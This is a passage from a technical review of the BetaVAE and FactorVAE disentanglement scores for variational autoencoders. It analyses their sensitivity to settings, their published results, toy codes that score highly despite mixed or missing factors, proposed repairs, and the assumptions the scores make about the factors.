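The reduction to one index matters most, because it discards everything a linear classifier could learn from the overall pattern of differences. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018), which introduced a rival measure based on mutual information, criticises the BetaVAE score for not checking whether factors line up with individual dimensions. It presents the vote for the smallest variance as a way to add that check.

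The check is only partial. For the previous section's code, which mixes v_1 and v_2 equally, the FactorVAE score is 67%, the same as the BetaVAE score, because fixing either factor halves the variance of both mixed dimensions. Now mix the factors unequally:

z_1 = 0.8v_1 + 0.6v_2, z_2 = 0.6v_1 − 0.8v_2, z_3 = v_3

For independent factors with variance 1, the normalised variances are as follows:

| Fixed factor | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 |
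|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| v_2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 |
| v_3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The smallest variance is in a different dimension for each factor, so the score is practically 100%, even though z_1 and z_2 both depend heavily on two factors. A much slighter imbalance would have the same effect in this idealised code. When v_1 is fixed, only v_2 can change z_1 and z_2, so the ratio of their variances is the same in every batch, and the same dimension always has the smaller variance. The FactorVAE score therefore only partly answers the second complaint. Each factor needs a dimension that it affects more than the other factors do, but the other factors can still affect that dimension.

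### Sensitivity to settings

Kim and Mnih tested how much each score depends on its settings. They evaluated one β-VAE, fully trained on dSprites, with ten random seeds for each combination of settings. Because the model never changed, any change in the score came from the evaluation.

For the BetaVAE score, Kim and Mnih varied L and the number of training steps for the linear classifier, keeping the optimiser and learning rate that Higgins and colleagues had used. The score kept rising with more training steps, so a low score could mean either a poor code or too little classifier training. They suggested a less noisy way to fit the classifier.

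"Disentangling by Factorising" varied L and the number of votes used to compute the FactorVAE score, and found the score much less sensitive to its settings than the BetaVAE score is. The paper settled on L = 100 and 800 votes, although its definition of the classifier gives 500. The discrepancy makes little practical difference. If the true accuracy is 80%, sampling gives a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points with 800 test votes and 1.8 with 500.

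The test supports the complaint about optimisation, but it covered only one trained model. In their conclusion, Kim and Mnih call the new score free of hyperparameters, which is too strong. In the main text, they say more accurately that it has no optimisation hyperparameters to tune. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* still objects that classifier-based measures tend to be ad hoc and sensitive to their settings.

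Batch size is one setting that can affect the score, because small batches add errors even when fixing a factor clearly reduces the variance of one dimension. Suppose that fixing a factor halves the variance of one dimension and leaves a second, independent dimension unchanged. If the codes are normally distributed, the second dimension will still have the smaller variance in about 10% of batches of 16 images, but in only about 0.3% of batches of 64.

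Large batches have the opposite drawback, since they turn slight differences in variance into reliable votes. If fixing the factor removes only a tenth of the first dimension's variance, that dimension gets the vote over the second one in about 66% of batches of 64 images and 95% of batches of 1,000. Experiments by Fil and colleagues with different values of L suggest that the BetaVAE score has the same problem. Two FactorVAE scores are strictly comparable only if the evaluators used the same L.

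### Computing cost

The FactorVAE score took Kim and Mnih a few seconds to compute, compared with about 30 minutes for the BetaVAE score. The shorter time made it practical to follow the score during training and to compare many models.

Most of the difference in running time probably came from the number of images. With the settings used, training the BetaVAE score's linear classifier required encoding 40 million images, if every step used new ones. The FactorVAE score needed 800 × 100 = 80,000 images for its votes, which is 500 times fewer. If running time were proportional to the number of images, 30 minutes would fall to 3.6 seconds.

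How much less data the FactorVAE score needs than the BetaVAE score therefore depends on the settings as well as the design. A majority vote needs far fewer data points than a linear classifier trained in small, noisy steps, but fitting the classifier with a faster method reduces the gap. With the settings in disentanglement_lib, the FactorVAE score requires about 970,000 images and the BetaVAE score 1.92 million, only about twice as many.

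### The original results

Kim and Mnih used the new score to compare β-VAE with their own training method, with ten random seeds per setting on dSprites. The main results were as follows:

| Dataset and result | β-VAE | FactorVAE models |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, best mean over seeds | about 0.73 (β = 4) | about 0.82 (γ = 40) |
| dSprites, best single model | 0.814 (β = 4) | 0.889 (γ = 35) |
| Shapes3D, best single model | 1.00 (β = 32) | 1.00 (γ = 7) |

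On dSprites, the FactorVAE and β-VAE settings with the best mean scores had about the same reconstruction error, around 45. FactorVAE thus improved the score without worsening reconstruction, which was the aim of the method. On Shapes3D, the two methods had similar best mean scores, but FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570).

The dSprites scores are not directly comparable with the BetaVAE score of 99.23% that Higgins and colleagues reported for β-VAE, partly because their experiment left out shape, which Kim and Mnih list among the five factors of dSprites. If all five counted, a code that always revealed the other four factors but never shape would score 0.80, close to the best mean scores.

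Latent traversals support this reading. In the highest-scoring models of both kinds, Kim and Mnih found separate dimensions for x-position, y-position and scale. The models had trouble with orientation and shape, β-VAE especially, and neither method captured shape reliably. Kim and Mnih attribute the problem with shape partly to the Gaussian latent dimensions, which are a poor fit for a factor with three separate categories.

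An earlier workshop version of the paper left shape out of both scores for this reason. In that version, Kim and Mnih found that β-VAE models had higher BetaVAE scores than FactorVAE scores. They attributed the inflated BetaVAE scores to the metric's failure when a model separates only K − 1 of the K factors, and confirmed this by looking at traversals. The two scores were similar for FactorVAE models, which separated all four remaining factors.

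Kim and Mnih also tested InfoWGAN-GP, a version of InfoGAN with a more stable training objective, because a discrete dimension might help with shape. They gave it four continuous dimensions and one categorical dimension with three values, one for each shape. The scores were disappointingly low. In the best run, the model learned only scale as a separate property and encoded information about position in the categorical dimension. The low scores may be due more to this model than to discrete codes in general, since Kim and Mnih did not tune its architecture extensively.

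The same paper introduced both the FactorVAE training method and the score that favours it, which is a reason for caution. However, the workshop version reports that FactorVAE models also did better on the BetaVAE score, so the choice of score does not explain their advantage. A larger study by Locatello and colleagues gives more reason to doubt that advantage. It compared six training methods on eight datasets and found that the methods' scores overlapped heavily. No method was consistently best, and the random seed and regularisation strength mattered more than the choice of method.

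### Settings in disentanglement_lib

The implementation in disentanglement_lib estimates the standard deviations from 10,000 random images and uses a batch of 64 images for each vote. It builds the classifier from 10,000 votes and tests it on 5,000 new ones, which removes the upward bias described above. If the true accuracy is 80%, the sampling error with 5,000 test votes is about 0.6 percentage points.

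Deciding which dimensions have collapsed requires a judgement. Kim and Mnih remove a dimension if the encoder's distribution equals the prior, but a trained network rarely matches the prior exactly, and they give no tolerance. Locatello and colleagues say that they exclude dimensions whose mean representation has a variance below 0.05. However, the library's code compares the square root of the variance with the threshold, so a threshold of 0.05 removes only dimensions with a variance below 0.0025.

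In their method for ranking models without labels, Duan and colleagues instead count a dimension as informative if its KL divergence from the prior exceeds 0.01. To compare this with the other thresholds, suppose that σ_j is the same for every image and that the variance of the means and σ_j² sum to 1, as the prior encourages. The average KL divergence is then −½ log(1 − Var(μ_j)), and a value of 0.01 corresponds to a variance of about 0.02. A weakly used dimension with a variance of 0.01 would count as collapsed under this rule and under the published threshold of 0.05, but the library's code would keep it, and it could receive votes.

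With these settings, the scores are fairly reproducible. Locatello and colleagues computed each score twice for the same models and got similar rankings both times when they used 10,000 examples. With only 100 examples, the rankings were clearly less stable, but the FactorVAE score was among the least affected of the measures they tested.

Differences between training runs cause more variation. On dSprites, the training method and regularisation strength together explained 55% of the variance in the FactorVAE score, compared with 64% for the BetaVAE score. Since repeated evaluations of the same model agree well, most of the remaining 45% of the FactorVAE variance probably reflects real differences between models trained from different random seeds. A single trained model is therefore weak evidence about a training method, even if the evaluator collects many votes.

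## Which bad representations get a high score?

Both scores can reach 100% for codes that mix the factors heavily, and the BetaVAE score can do so even when the code omits a factor. The examples below explain why using toy codes, since their faults are known exactly and their scores can be found with short calculations. Unless stated otherwise, the K factors are independent and standard normal, each latent dimension is a weighted sum of factors, and L is large enough that chance variation is negligible.

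### When is each score perfect?

For large L, all of the BetaVAE score's data points for factor k lie close to one location r_k, the vector of average absolute differences between images that share v_k. A linear classifier can separate any set of distinct locations by choosing the nearest one. The squared distance from a data point d to r_k is

|d − r_k|² = |d|² − 2r_k · d + |r_k|²

Since |d|² is the same for every factor, the nearest location is the one with the highest value of 2r_k · d − |r_k|², which is linear in d. If several factors have the same location, the classifier can get only one of them right. Therefore:

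BetaVAE score = number of distinct locations / K

For the FactorVAE score, a factor wins the dimension where it explains the largest share of the variance, and each dimension can stand for only one factor. If there are no ties:

FactorVAE score = number of different winning dimensions / K

Neither formula includes the distance between locations or the size of the winning share, so a slight difference scores as well as a large one if L is large enough to reveal it.

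### Missing factors

Suppose a code stores m of the K factors in one clean dimension each and contains nothing about the others. If two images share a stored factor, the difference in its dimension is 0, while the other dimensions have an average difference of 1.13. If they share a missing factor, all m dimensions have an average difference of 1.13, whichever missing factor it is. This gives m + 1 distinct patterns of average differences, so the BetaVAE score is (m + 1)/K.

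A representation that stores only m of the K factors, each in its own dimension, gets a FactorVAE score of m/K. When a stored factor is fixed, its dimension has the lowest variance, so the classifier identifies the factor correctly. When a missing factor is fixed, every dimension keeps its full variance, and which one comes out lowest is random. The votes for missing factors therefore scatter over the m dimensions without outnumbering those for the stored factors, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

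When a representation encodes all but one of the K factors (m = K − 1), its BetaVAE score is 100%, because the classifier can identify the missing factor by elimination. Kim and Mnih found this fault in a β-VAE trained on dSprites, which used three dimensions for x-position, y-position and scale and ignored orientation. They did not count shape as a factor, so K = 4 and m = 3. The formulas give a BetaVAE score of 100%, which matches their measurement, and a FactorVAE score of 75%. If they had counted shape as a fifth factor, the formulas would give 80% for BetaVAE and 60% for FactorVAE.

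On a dataset with only two factors, a code can get a perfect BetaVAE score by capturing just one of them. This explains why models with a single latent dimension scored 100% in the *NashAE* experiments.

Kim and Mnih want a code that leaves out some factors to score below 100%, but Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke argue in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) that a measure of modularity should give it a high score, because such a code can still be perfectly modular. These views are compatible, since the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores both combine modularity with a crude test of whether the code contains each factor, and an evaluator may want to measure only one of these. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), which derives measures from logical definitions, recommends measuring them separately. One of its toy codes is constant, and therefore modular but useless. Both scores are 0.33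 for this code when there are three factors.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia et al.) gives 3/K for both scores in its example of a modular code with missing factors. The derivation above doesn't support this as a general result, because the BetaVAE score is 3/K only when m = 2 and the FactorVAE score is 3/K only when m = 3. For a given code with missing factors, the two scores differ by 1/K if the evaluator has removed the uninformative dimensions. They can come close only if such dimensions remain, and the paper's description of the FactorVAE score doesn't include a step that removes them.

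### Uninformative dimensions left in the code

Now add n dimensions of pure noise to the code that stores m factors. The stored factors still win their own dimensions. When a missing factor is fixed, all m + n dimensions keep their full variance, so the vote goes to a noise dimension with probability n/(m + n). Only missing factors produce votes there, so the classifier assigns each noise dimension to one of them and is right for one in K − m of these votes. The score becomes

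FactorVAE score = m/K + (K − m)/K · n/(m + n) · 1/(K − m) = (m + n/(m + n))/K

As the number of unused dimensions kept, n, grows, the FactorVAE score approaches (m + 1)/K, the BetaVAE score. The model that ignores orientation encodes m = 3 of the K = 4 factors. If its code has ten dimensions and the evaluator keeps the seven unused ones, its FactorVAE score rises from 75% to 92.5%.

The true effect can be even larger, because the mean representation is a deterministic function of the image and its small fluctuations may not be pure noise. Suppose a nearly collapsed dimension has a variance of only 0.0001, but orientation accounts for 40% of it. Dividing by the standard deviation scales this variance up to 1. Fixing orientation then lowers it to 0.6, and in large batches the dimension gets every vote for orientation. The score returns to 100%, although the signal is so weak compared with the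 encoder's noise that the decoder can hardly use it.

The pruning rule can therefore matter as much as the training method. The threshold in Locatello and colleagues' code is much more lenient than the one in their paper, as the previous section explained. Recent papers don't always mention pruning. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026), for example, describes the normalisation and the vote but no pruning. Without knowing the pruning rule, a reader can't tell whether a score of 80% on five factors means that the representation captured four factors or only three.

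### Mixed factors

A rotation is the simplest way to mix two factors. For an angle θ, let

z_1 = cos θ · v_1 + sin θ · v_2, z_2 = −sin θ · v_1 + cos θ · v_2

At θ = 0° the code is perfect, and at 45° both dimensions depend equally on both factors. Fixing v_1 leaves a variance of sin²θ in z_1 and cos²θ in z_2, and fixing v_2 swaps these variances. Below 45°, sin²θ is smaller than cos²θ, so z_1 always has the lower variance when v_1 is fixed, and z_2 always does when v_2 is fixed.

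The BetaVAE score behaves the same way. If two images share v_1, only v_2 differs between them, so the absolute differences in z_1 and z_2 are sin θ and cos θ times the same number. If they share v_2, the two multipliers swap. A linear classifier can therefore identify the shared factor from which average difference is smaller.

| θ | Variance left in z_1 with v_1 fixed | Variance left in z_2 with v_1 fixed | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
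|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 15° | 0.07 | 0.93 | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100% | 100% |
| 44° | 0.48 | 0.52 | 100% | 100% |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

Both scores are 100% below 45°, fall to chance level at exactly 45°, and return to 100% above 45°, where the dimensions exchange roles. As in the earlier example of unequal mixing, this doesn't require a large L.

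The result extends beyond rotations. Almost any code of two or more dimensions has a FactorVAE score of 100% if every dimension is a weighted sum of the same two factors. The factors' shares of each dimension's variance add up to 1, so the dimension where v_1 has its largest share is also where v_2 has its smallest. The two factors therefore have their largest shares in different dimensions, unless all dimensions have the same shares.

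Unlike the rotation example, the following code supports the distinction that *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* draws between the two scores. A single dimension contains three factors, which account for 60%, 30% and 10% of its variance. The average differences are then 0.71, 0.94 and 1.07, depending on which factor is shared. These values are distinct, so the BetaVAE score approaches 100%, while the FactorVAE score is 1/3 because there is only one dimension to pick. A high FactorVAE score thus rules out putting several factors into one dimension, but not spreading each factor over several.

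The single-dimension code also shows how much L matters. With 64 pairs per data point, chance variation would make a classifier confuse the two weaker factors in about a quarter of cases, compared with less than 1% with 1,000 pairs. Noise in trained encoders has a similar effect, so a real score would fall gradually as θ approaches 45°, and with a larger L it would fall at angles closer to 45°. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* reports that as L increased, the BetaVAE scores of 20 trained VAEs rose, the gaps between models shrank and the ranking changed.

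### Two published counterexamples

Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed a three-factor code in which every dimension depends heavily on every factor:

z_1 = 0.5v_1 + 0.4v_2 + 0.5v_3
z_2 = 0.4v_1 + 0.5v_2 + 0.5v_3
z_3 = 0.4v_1 + 0.4v_2 + 0.6v_3

Using 10,000 data points and batches of 128, they measured a FactorVAE score of 1. This is easy to verify. The total variances of the three dimensions are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.68. Fixing v_1 removes 0.5² = 0.25 from the first, which leaves 0.41/0.66 = 0.62. The other normalised variances follow in the same way:

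| Fixed factor | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 | **0.62** | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| v_2 | 0.76 | **0.62** | 0.76 |
| v_3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | **0.47** |

Fixing each factor gives a different dimension the smallest variance, so the score is 100% for large batches. A batch of 128 is large enough. The remaining factors change all three dimensions almost together, so the gap between the smallest variance and the next smallest is about ten times its random error.

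In this code, z_1 depends equally on v_1 and v_3, but the vote table assigns it to v_1 because v_3 has an even larger share of z_3. A perfect score therefore only requires each factor to have its largest share in a different dimension. The factor doesn't have to be the main influence on that dimension.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested the BetaVAE score on a code for three uniformly distributed factors. For each image, z_1 copies v_1 or v_2, z_2 copies v_2 or v_3, and z_3 copies v_1 or v_3, each with probability one half. With the same number of data points and batch size, the score was 0.9967.

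To see why, suppose the factors range from 0 to 1 and the pairs share v_1. In a quarter of pairs, z_1 copies v_1 in both images, so the difference is 0. In the rest, the two values of z_1 are independent and differ by 1/3 on average. The average difference across all pairs is therefore 1/4 for z_1, and the same for z_3. Since z_2 never copies v_1, its average is 1/3. The dimension with the *largest* average difference therefore identifies the shared factor, the reverse of what the score's designers intended. Allowing for chance variation with 128 pairs, this rule should be right about 99.6% of the time, in line with the measured value.

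The FactorVAE score handles this code much better, giving it about 41% in large batches, not far above the chance level of 33%. If v_1 is fixed at a moderate value, z_1 and z_3 tie for the smallest variance, and if it is fixed near 0 or 1, z_2 has the smallest variance. The example is somewhat artificial because the mean representation can't choose at random, although an encoder could switch between factors depending on some other detail of the image.

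### Duplicated factors

Storing a factor in two dimensions does not lower the FactorVAE score, as the vote table in the previous section showed. It does not lower the BetaVAE score either, because the factor is still stored in a different place from the other factors.

Carbonneau and colleagues tested three codes of this kind. The first stored each of four angles as a sine and a cosine, the second copied each of four factors into two dimensions, and the third copied each of two factors into four dimensions. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were 1.0 for all three codes, while the mutual information gap (MIG), introduced in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, was 0.0. MIG compares how much information the most informative dimension and the second most informative dimension contain about a factor, so an exact copy reduces the gap to zero.

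*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* treats duplication as a fault, on the grounds that once one dimension reliably represents a factor, no other needs to. In its example, one of 200 trained β-VAEs ranked above 75% of the others by BetaVAE score but above only 26% by MIG. Two of this model's dimensions rotated the shape in opposite directions, almost mirroring each other. However, the example doesn't isolate the effect of duplication, because the model also mixed the x- and y-positions and properly separated only scale.

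Duplicates can also cause trouble when editing images. If z_1 and z_2 match for every training image, changing only one of them gives the decoder a combination it has never received.

One argument against penalising duplicates is that two dimensions work better than one for some factors, such as the angles discussed earlier. Carbonneau and colleagues add that many useful factors are composites. For example, a speaker's identity includes pitch, speech rate and other qualities that even experts can't fully list, and a light source has a position, direction, colour and intensity. It makes little sense to require a single dimension for such a factor.

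Ignoring duplicate latents is also consistent with the definition of disentanglement in the original papers. It is a fault only if the user needs a single latent to control each factor, and a separate measure of compactness would then show the problem more clearly.

### Lucky dimensions in large codes

A code with many dimensions has more chances to contain a winner for each factor. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) calls such a winner a "lucky" dimension. The study examined networks that learn by giving similar codes to altered copies of the same image, which typically need about 1,000 dimensions. Its argument uses two factors that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the following code:

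z_1 = ⅓v_1 + ⅔v_2, z_2 = ⅔v_1 + ⅓v_2, all other dimensions = ½(v_1 + v_2)

When v_1 is fixed, the variance is 1/9 in z_1, 1/36 in z_2 and 1/16 in each of the other dimensions, so z_2 has the lowest variance. The study doesn't divide by the overall variance, but doing so gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, which leaves z_2 lowest. When v_2 is fixed, z_1 has the lowest variance. Both scores are therefore 100%, even if the code has 1,000 dimensions and 998 of them mix the factors equally.

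An experiment on dSprites supports the argument. The study compared a randomly initialised encoder with 1,000 dimensions and a trained model with ten. The trained model was a DIP-VAE-II, a VAE with an extra penalty on correlations between latent dimensions. The results, in per cent, include MED, a new measure proposed in the study:

| Code | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score | MED |
|---|---|---|---|
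| Trained DIP-VAE-II, 10 dimensions | 81.5 | 58.6 | 14.7 |
| Untrained encoder, 1,000 dimensions | 82.7 | 61.4 | 3.8 |

The untrained encoder did slightly better on both scores. Two factors can't both dominate the same dimension, so when each vote is for the best of 1,000 dimensions, the votes for different factors will often go to different dimensions by chance alone.

But a large code does not guarantee a high score. BYOL, one of the trained networks with 1,000 dimensions, had the best scores of the methods tested on dSprites (93.2% and 91.6%). On Shapes3D it scored 91.5% and 82.5%, below the 100% and 92.4% of an ordinary ten-dimensional β-VAE. The study also couldn't separate the effect of code size from that of the training method, because BYOL is hard to train with a small code. The comparison with the untrained encoder is stronger evidence about the effect of size. At the least, it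 shows that scores from codes of very different sizes are not comparable.

### Controlled experiments

Carbonneau and colleagues calculated codes directly from factor values instead of using trained networks, so that they could change one property of the codes at a time. Most of their experiments used eight uniformly distributed factors, eight code dimensions and 20,000 samples, and they averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Where a metric needed discrete factors, they divided each factor's range into ten equal bins. They rescaled both scores so that chance level was 0.

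The first code added noise to the factor values v: z = (1 − α)v + αn, where n is uniform noise and α rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Both scores were perfect without noise, close to 0 for pure noise and quite robust in between. At α = 0.6, a factor explains only 31% of the variance of its own dimension, but it explains none in the other seven, so the classifier can still identify the factor from a large enough batch. At α = 0.8, the factor explains only 6%.

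Carbonneau and colleagues consider this robustness to noise a strength in a measure of modularity, because the noise doesn't mix the factors. It also makes a high score weak evidence of explicitness, since nobody could recover factor values precisely from a code that is 69% noise.

In one test of falling modularity and compactness, each dimension combined its own factor with the previous one, z_j = (1 − α)v_j + αv_(j−1), and the first dimension used the last factor as its neighbour. As α increases, every dimension depends on two factors and every factor affects two dimensions. An ideal measure of modularity would fall steadily, but both scores stayed high. The BetaVAE score was perfect even at α = 0.5, where each dimension is an equal mixture of two factors.

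At equal mixing, the BetaVAE score fell to chance for the rotated code but not for the ring of eight. The rotated code has only two factors, and both affect the same two dimensions. In the ring of eight, each factor affects a different pair of neighbouring dimensions, so there are still eight distinct locations. The FactorVAE score drops in theory to 50% at α = 0.5, or 43% after rescaling, because each factor ties between two dimensions and every dimension receives equal numbers of votes from two factors. For any α clearly below 0.5, it remains at 100% in large batches.

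**Nonlinear relations.** The last of these codes kept one factor per dimension but passed each factor through a curve, which was almost straight at α = 0 and a steep tangent function at α = 1. The curve always rose, so the code remained perfectly modular and compact. Many metrics still gave it less than a perfect score, and Carbonneau and colleagues list both the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores as unsuitable for nonlinear relations.

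They attribute this to the bins, and a calculation for the FactorVAE score supports that explanation. At α = 1, the middle eight bins of a factor all map to codes within 0.02 of 0.5, while the two outer bins spread over the rest of the range from 0 to 1. Fixing a factor to an outer bin therefore leaves its dimension with almost three times its overall variance, and the score selects another dimension, whose normalized variance is lower. The problem should not arise in dSprites or Shapes3D, where an evaluator can hold a factor at an exact value, because a modular dimension is then constant however curved its relation to the factor is.

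Carbonneau and colleagues conclude from their experiments that neither score properly measures modularity, compactness or explicitness, and they advise great caution in using them. *L-VAE* (2025) cites their review and uses their code, but still measures modularity with these two scores.

### Proposed repairs

*Enriching Disentanglement* addresses the central weakness by using the size of the remaining variance, not just which dimension has the least. One of its modularity measures fixes the factor that a dimension should encode, varies the others and measures how much the dimension still changes. For the rotated code this is sin²θ, which rises smoothly from 0 to 0.5. The evaluator must know which dimension belongs to which factor, and must test informativeness separately because a constant code gets a perfect score. The paper's comparison with the FactorVAE score is less useful because its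 implementation of that score probably differs from the original. It lists scores of 0 for two toy codes, but a majority-vote classifier always classifies at least 1/K of the votes used to build it correctly.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues propose 3CharM, which uses mutual information. For each dimension, it finds the factor with the highest mutual information and subtracts the value for the runner-up. Each factor then receives the largest gap among the dimensions where it ranks first, or 0 if there are none. In their code of three weighted sums, v_3 ties with the leading factor in both z_1 and z_2, so these gaps are 0 and the total is low. Missing factors also lower the total, but duplicate dimensions do not. Carbonneau and colleagues tested the same formula under the name DCIMIG and found it vulnerable to noise. MED also uses mutual information but takes all dimensions into account, so the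 untrained encoder with 1,000 dimensions did badly on it.

*Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) reverses the sampling. The evaluator varies one factor, fixes all the others and records the dimension with the highest variance. The paper reports that this score agrees better with visual judgements than the FactorVAE score does, but it has the same problem with rotated codes. Varying only v_1 gives z_1 a variance of cos²θ and z_2 a variance of sin²θ, so the evaluator records z_1 at every angle below 45°. The method also needs many images that differ in a single factor. Carbonneau and colleagues had too few such samples among their 20,000, so even a perfect code scored below 1.

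Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, raise the opposite concern, that existing scores unfairly give rotated codes low scores. The usual prior is the same in every direction. In an ordinary VAE, the encoder's independent Gaussian noise in each dimension encourages factors to line up with the axes, but some other autoencoders lack this pressure and might separate the factors perfectly along other directions.

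Their PCA FactorVAE metric looks for these directions:

1. Fix one factor at a random value, encode L images and apply PCA to their codes.
2. Keep the direction u_i with the smallest variance.
3. Repeat this N times for each factor and find the unit vector u* that maximises Σ_i (u* · u_i)², which is the direction that best matches all the u_i.
4. For each u_i, predict the factor whose u* is most similar to it by cosine similarity. The metric is the accuracy of these predictions.

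Saha and colleagues trained each model with six latent dimensions and ten random seeds. These are some of their mean scores, in per cent:

| Model | dSprites: FactorVAE score | dSprites: PCA version | Shapes3D: FactorVAE score | Shapes3D: PCA version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 64.8 | 75.6 | 56.2 | 55.0 |
| β-TCVAE | 75.6 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 61.8 | 70.7 | 51.9 | 48.9 |
| RAE | 64.2 | 82.0 | 53.6 | 70.9 |
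| AVAE | 59.0 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 91.9 |

RAE and AVAE, which have deterministic encoders, improved the most. On Shapes3D, latent traversals of the AVAE along the new directions changed almost one factor at a time, which suggests that its ordinary FactorVAE score was too low. Saha and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent except for the β-TCVAE on dSprites, but the scores of the VAE and DIP-VAE-I also fell slightly on Shapes3D.

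The PCA version of the metric is much more permissive. It gives the rotated code 100% at every angle, including 45°, because fixing v_1 always leaves one direction with no variance. It also gives 100% to the three weighted sums and to any other invertible linear mixture. Saha and colleagues partly compensate by checking separately whether the directions are perpendicular. Even so, a high score means only that someone with factor labels could find useful directions, not that the individual dimensions are meaningful.

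Collapsed dimensions may also be a problem, because the published algorithm has no pruning or normalisation. If the codes are mean representations, a collapsed dimension has the smallest variance whichever factor is fixed. This could explain the drop for the β-TCVAE, whose training penalises total correlation more heavily, but Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Scores of the toy codes

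The table lists the theoretical scores for large L, before any rescaling for chance. Except in the row on noise dimensions, the evaluator has removed all uninformative dimensions.

| Code | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|
| m of K factors stored cleanly, the others missing (m < K) | (m + 1)/K | m/K |
| The same, with n noise dimensions kept | (m + 1)/K | (m + n/(m + n))/K |
| Two factors, rotated by less than 45° | 100% | 100% |
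| Two factors, rotated by exactly 45° | 50% | 50% |
| K factors in one dimension, with unequal shares | 100% | 1/K |
| Three weighted sums of three factors | 100% | 100% |
| Three dimensions that copy factors at random | 100% (99.67% measured with L = 128) | 41% |
| Ring of eight factors, neighbours mixed equally | 100% | 50% |
| Every factor stored, some more than once | 100% | 100% |
| Two lucky dimensions among 998 equal mixtures | 100% | 100% |

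## What do the scores assume about the factors?

Both scores assume that the evaluator has a complete list of the factors and can fix any one of them while the others vary independently. The toy codes in the previous section met these conditions, but most collections of photographs do not.

### Labels and control over the images

To compute either score, an evaluator must know which images share the value of the fixed factor. Each factor is fixed in turn, so the dataset needs labels for all K factors, although an image labelled only for size can still be used in a batch that fixes size. Kim and Mnih point out that human labels are expensive, can be inconsistent and may leave out factors that people find hard to identify.

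The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores require data in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary at random, so labels alone are not enough. Locatello and colleagues call this an intervention on the factor. Measures such as MIG and the disentanglement measure of Eastwood and Williams do not need interventions, because an evaluator can compute them from an ordinary labelled sample.

A simulator makes interventions easy because it can render any combination of factor values. A dataset that contains every combination also works. In dSprites, for example, the 23,040 images at each x-position cover every combination of the other factors. If every heart in a dataset were small, an evaluator could not fix the shape to a heart and vary its size over the full range. Kim and Mnih acknowledge this limitation of their score.

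A small labelled dataset may also have too few images that share a factor value. If a factor has 32 equally common values in a dataset of 1,000 images, only about 31 images share each value, fewer than the 64 that disentanglement_lib uses for one FactorVAE vote. The BetaVAE score needs fewer images per value because the shared value can change from pair to pair. Each group of 31 images contains 465 pairs, for a total of 14,880. But these pairs reuse the same 1,000 images, so they contain far less information than 14,880 independent pairs would.

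These requirements influence which data researchers use. In *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, Shi (2026) computed both scores on dSprites, which has labels for its factors. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits labelled only by digit, Shi instead measured how accurately a classifier could recognise the digit from the code.

### Matching continuous factors

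Two images can have exactly the same x-position if positions lie on a grid. But few images match exactly in a measured quantity such as body height, so the evaluator has to divide its range into bins and treat all values in a bin as equal. The "fixed" factor then still varies somewhat within each bin.

If the factor is uniformly distributed and there are B bins of equal width, the variance within each bin is 1/B² of the total. Ten bins leave 1% of the variance, and two bins, such as "small" and "large", leave 25%. If the factor is normally distributed and divided into ten equally full bins, the variance within each of the two middle bins is about 0.5% of the total, compared with 17% within each of the two outer bins.

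This remaining variation matters little when the code is clean, because the dimensions unrelated to the fixed factor keep their full variance. It can change the result when the code is noisy or relates to the factor through a steep curve, as in one of Carbonneau and colleagues' experiments. Narrower bins reduce the variation but contain fewer images. If 1,000 images are split equally, 10 bins hold 100 images each, while 100 bins hold 10 each.

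### How correlation changes the scores

In real data, factors tend to vary together. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of body height and foot length. Among people of the same height, foot length varies less than in the whole population, so fixing one factor partly fixes the other.

Let v_1 and v_2 follow standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8, and let the code be perfect, with z_1 = v_1 and z_2 = v_2. Fixing v_1 reduces the variance of z_1 to 0, but it also reduces the variance of z_2 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The smallest variance is still in the right dimension, so the FactorVAE score stays at 100%.

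The smaller margin matters once the code is noisy. Suppose v_1 explains only 60% of the variance of z_1 and the rest is noise, while z_2 is still an exact copy of v_2. The normalised variances are then:

| Fixed factor | z_1, independent factors | z_2, independent factors | z_1, correlated factors | z_2, correlated factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 | **0.40** | 1 | 0.40 | **0.36** |
| v_2 | 1 | **0** | 0.62 | **0** |

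When the factors are independent, a different dimension has the lowest normalized variance for each fixed factor, and the FactorVAE score is 100%. When the factors are correlated, z_2 has the lowest normalized variance whichever factor is fixed, and the score falls to 50%, even though the encoder is the same and neither dimension mixes the factors.

Correlation can also raise a score. If the factors are independent, a code that stores v_1 and v_2 cleanly but leaves out v_3 and v_4 has a BetaVAE score of 75%, because a classifier cannot distinguish the two missing factors. If v_3 instead has a correlation of 0.8 with v_1, two images that share v_3 also tend to have similar values of v_1. The average difference in z_1 for these pairs falls from 1.13 to 0.68, which distinguishes them from pairs that share v_4. The score rises to 100% even though the code still leaves out v_3 and v_4.

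Kim and Mnih say their score is unsuitable for data whose factors are not independent. An evaluator can sometimes restore independence by selecting images so that all combinations of factor values are equally common. This works only if every combination occurs in the data, and strong correlation makes some combinations rare.

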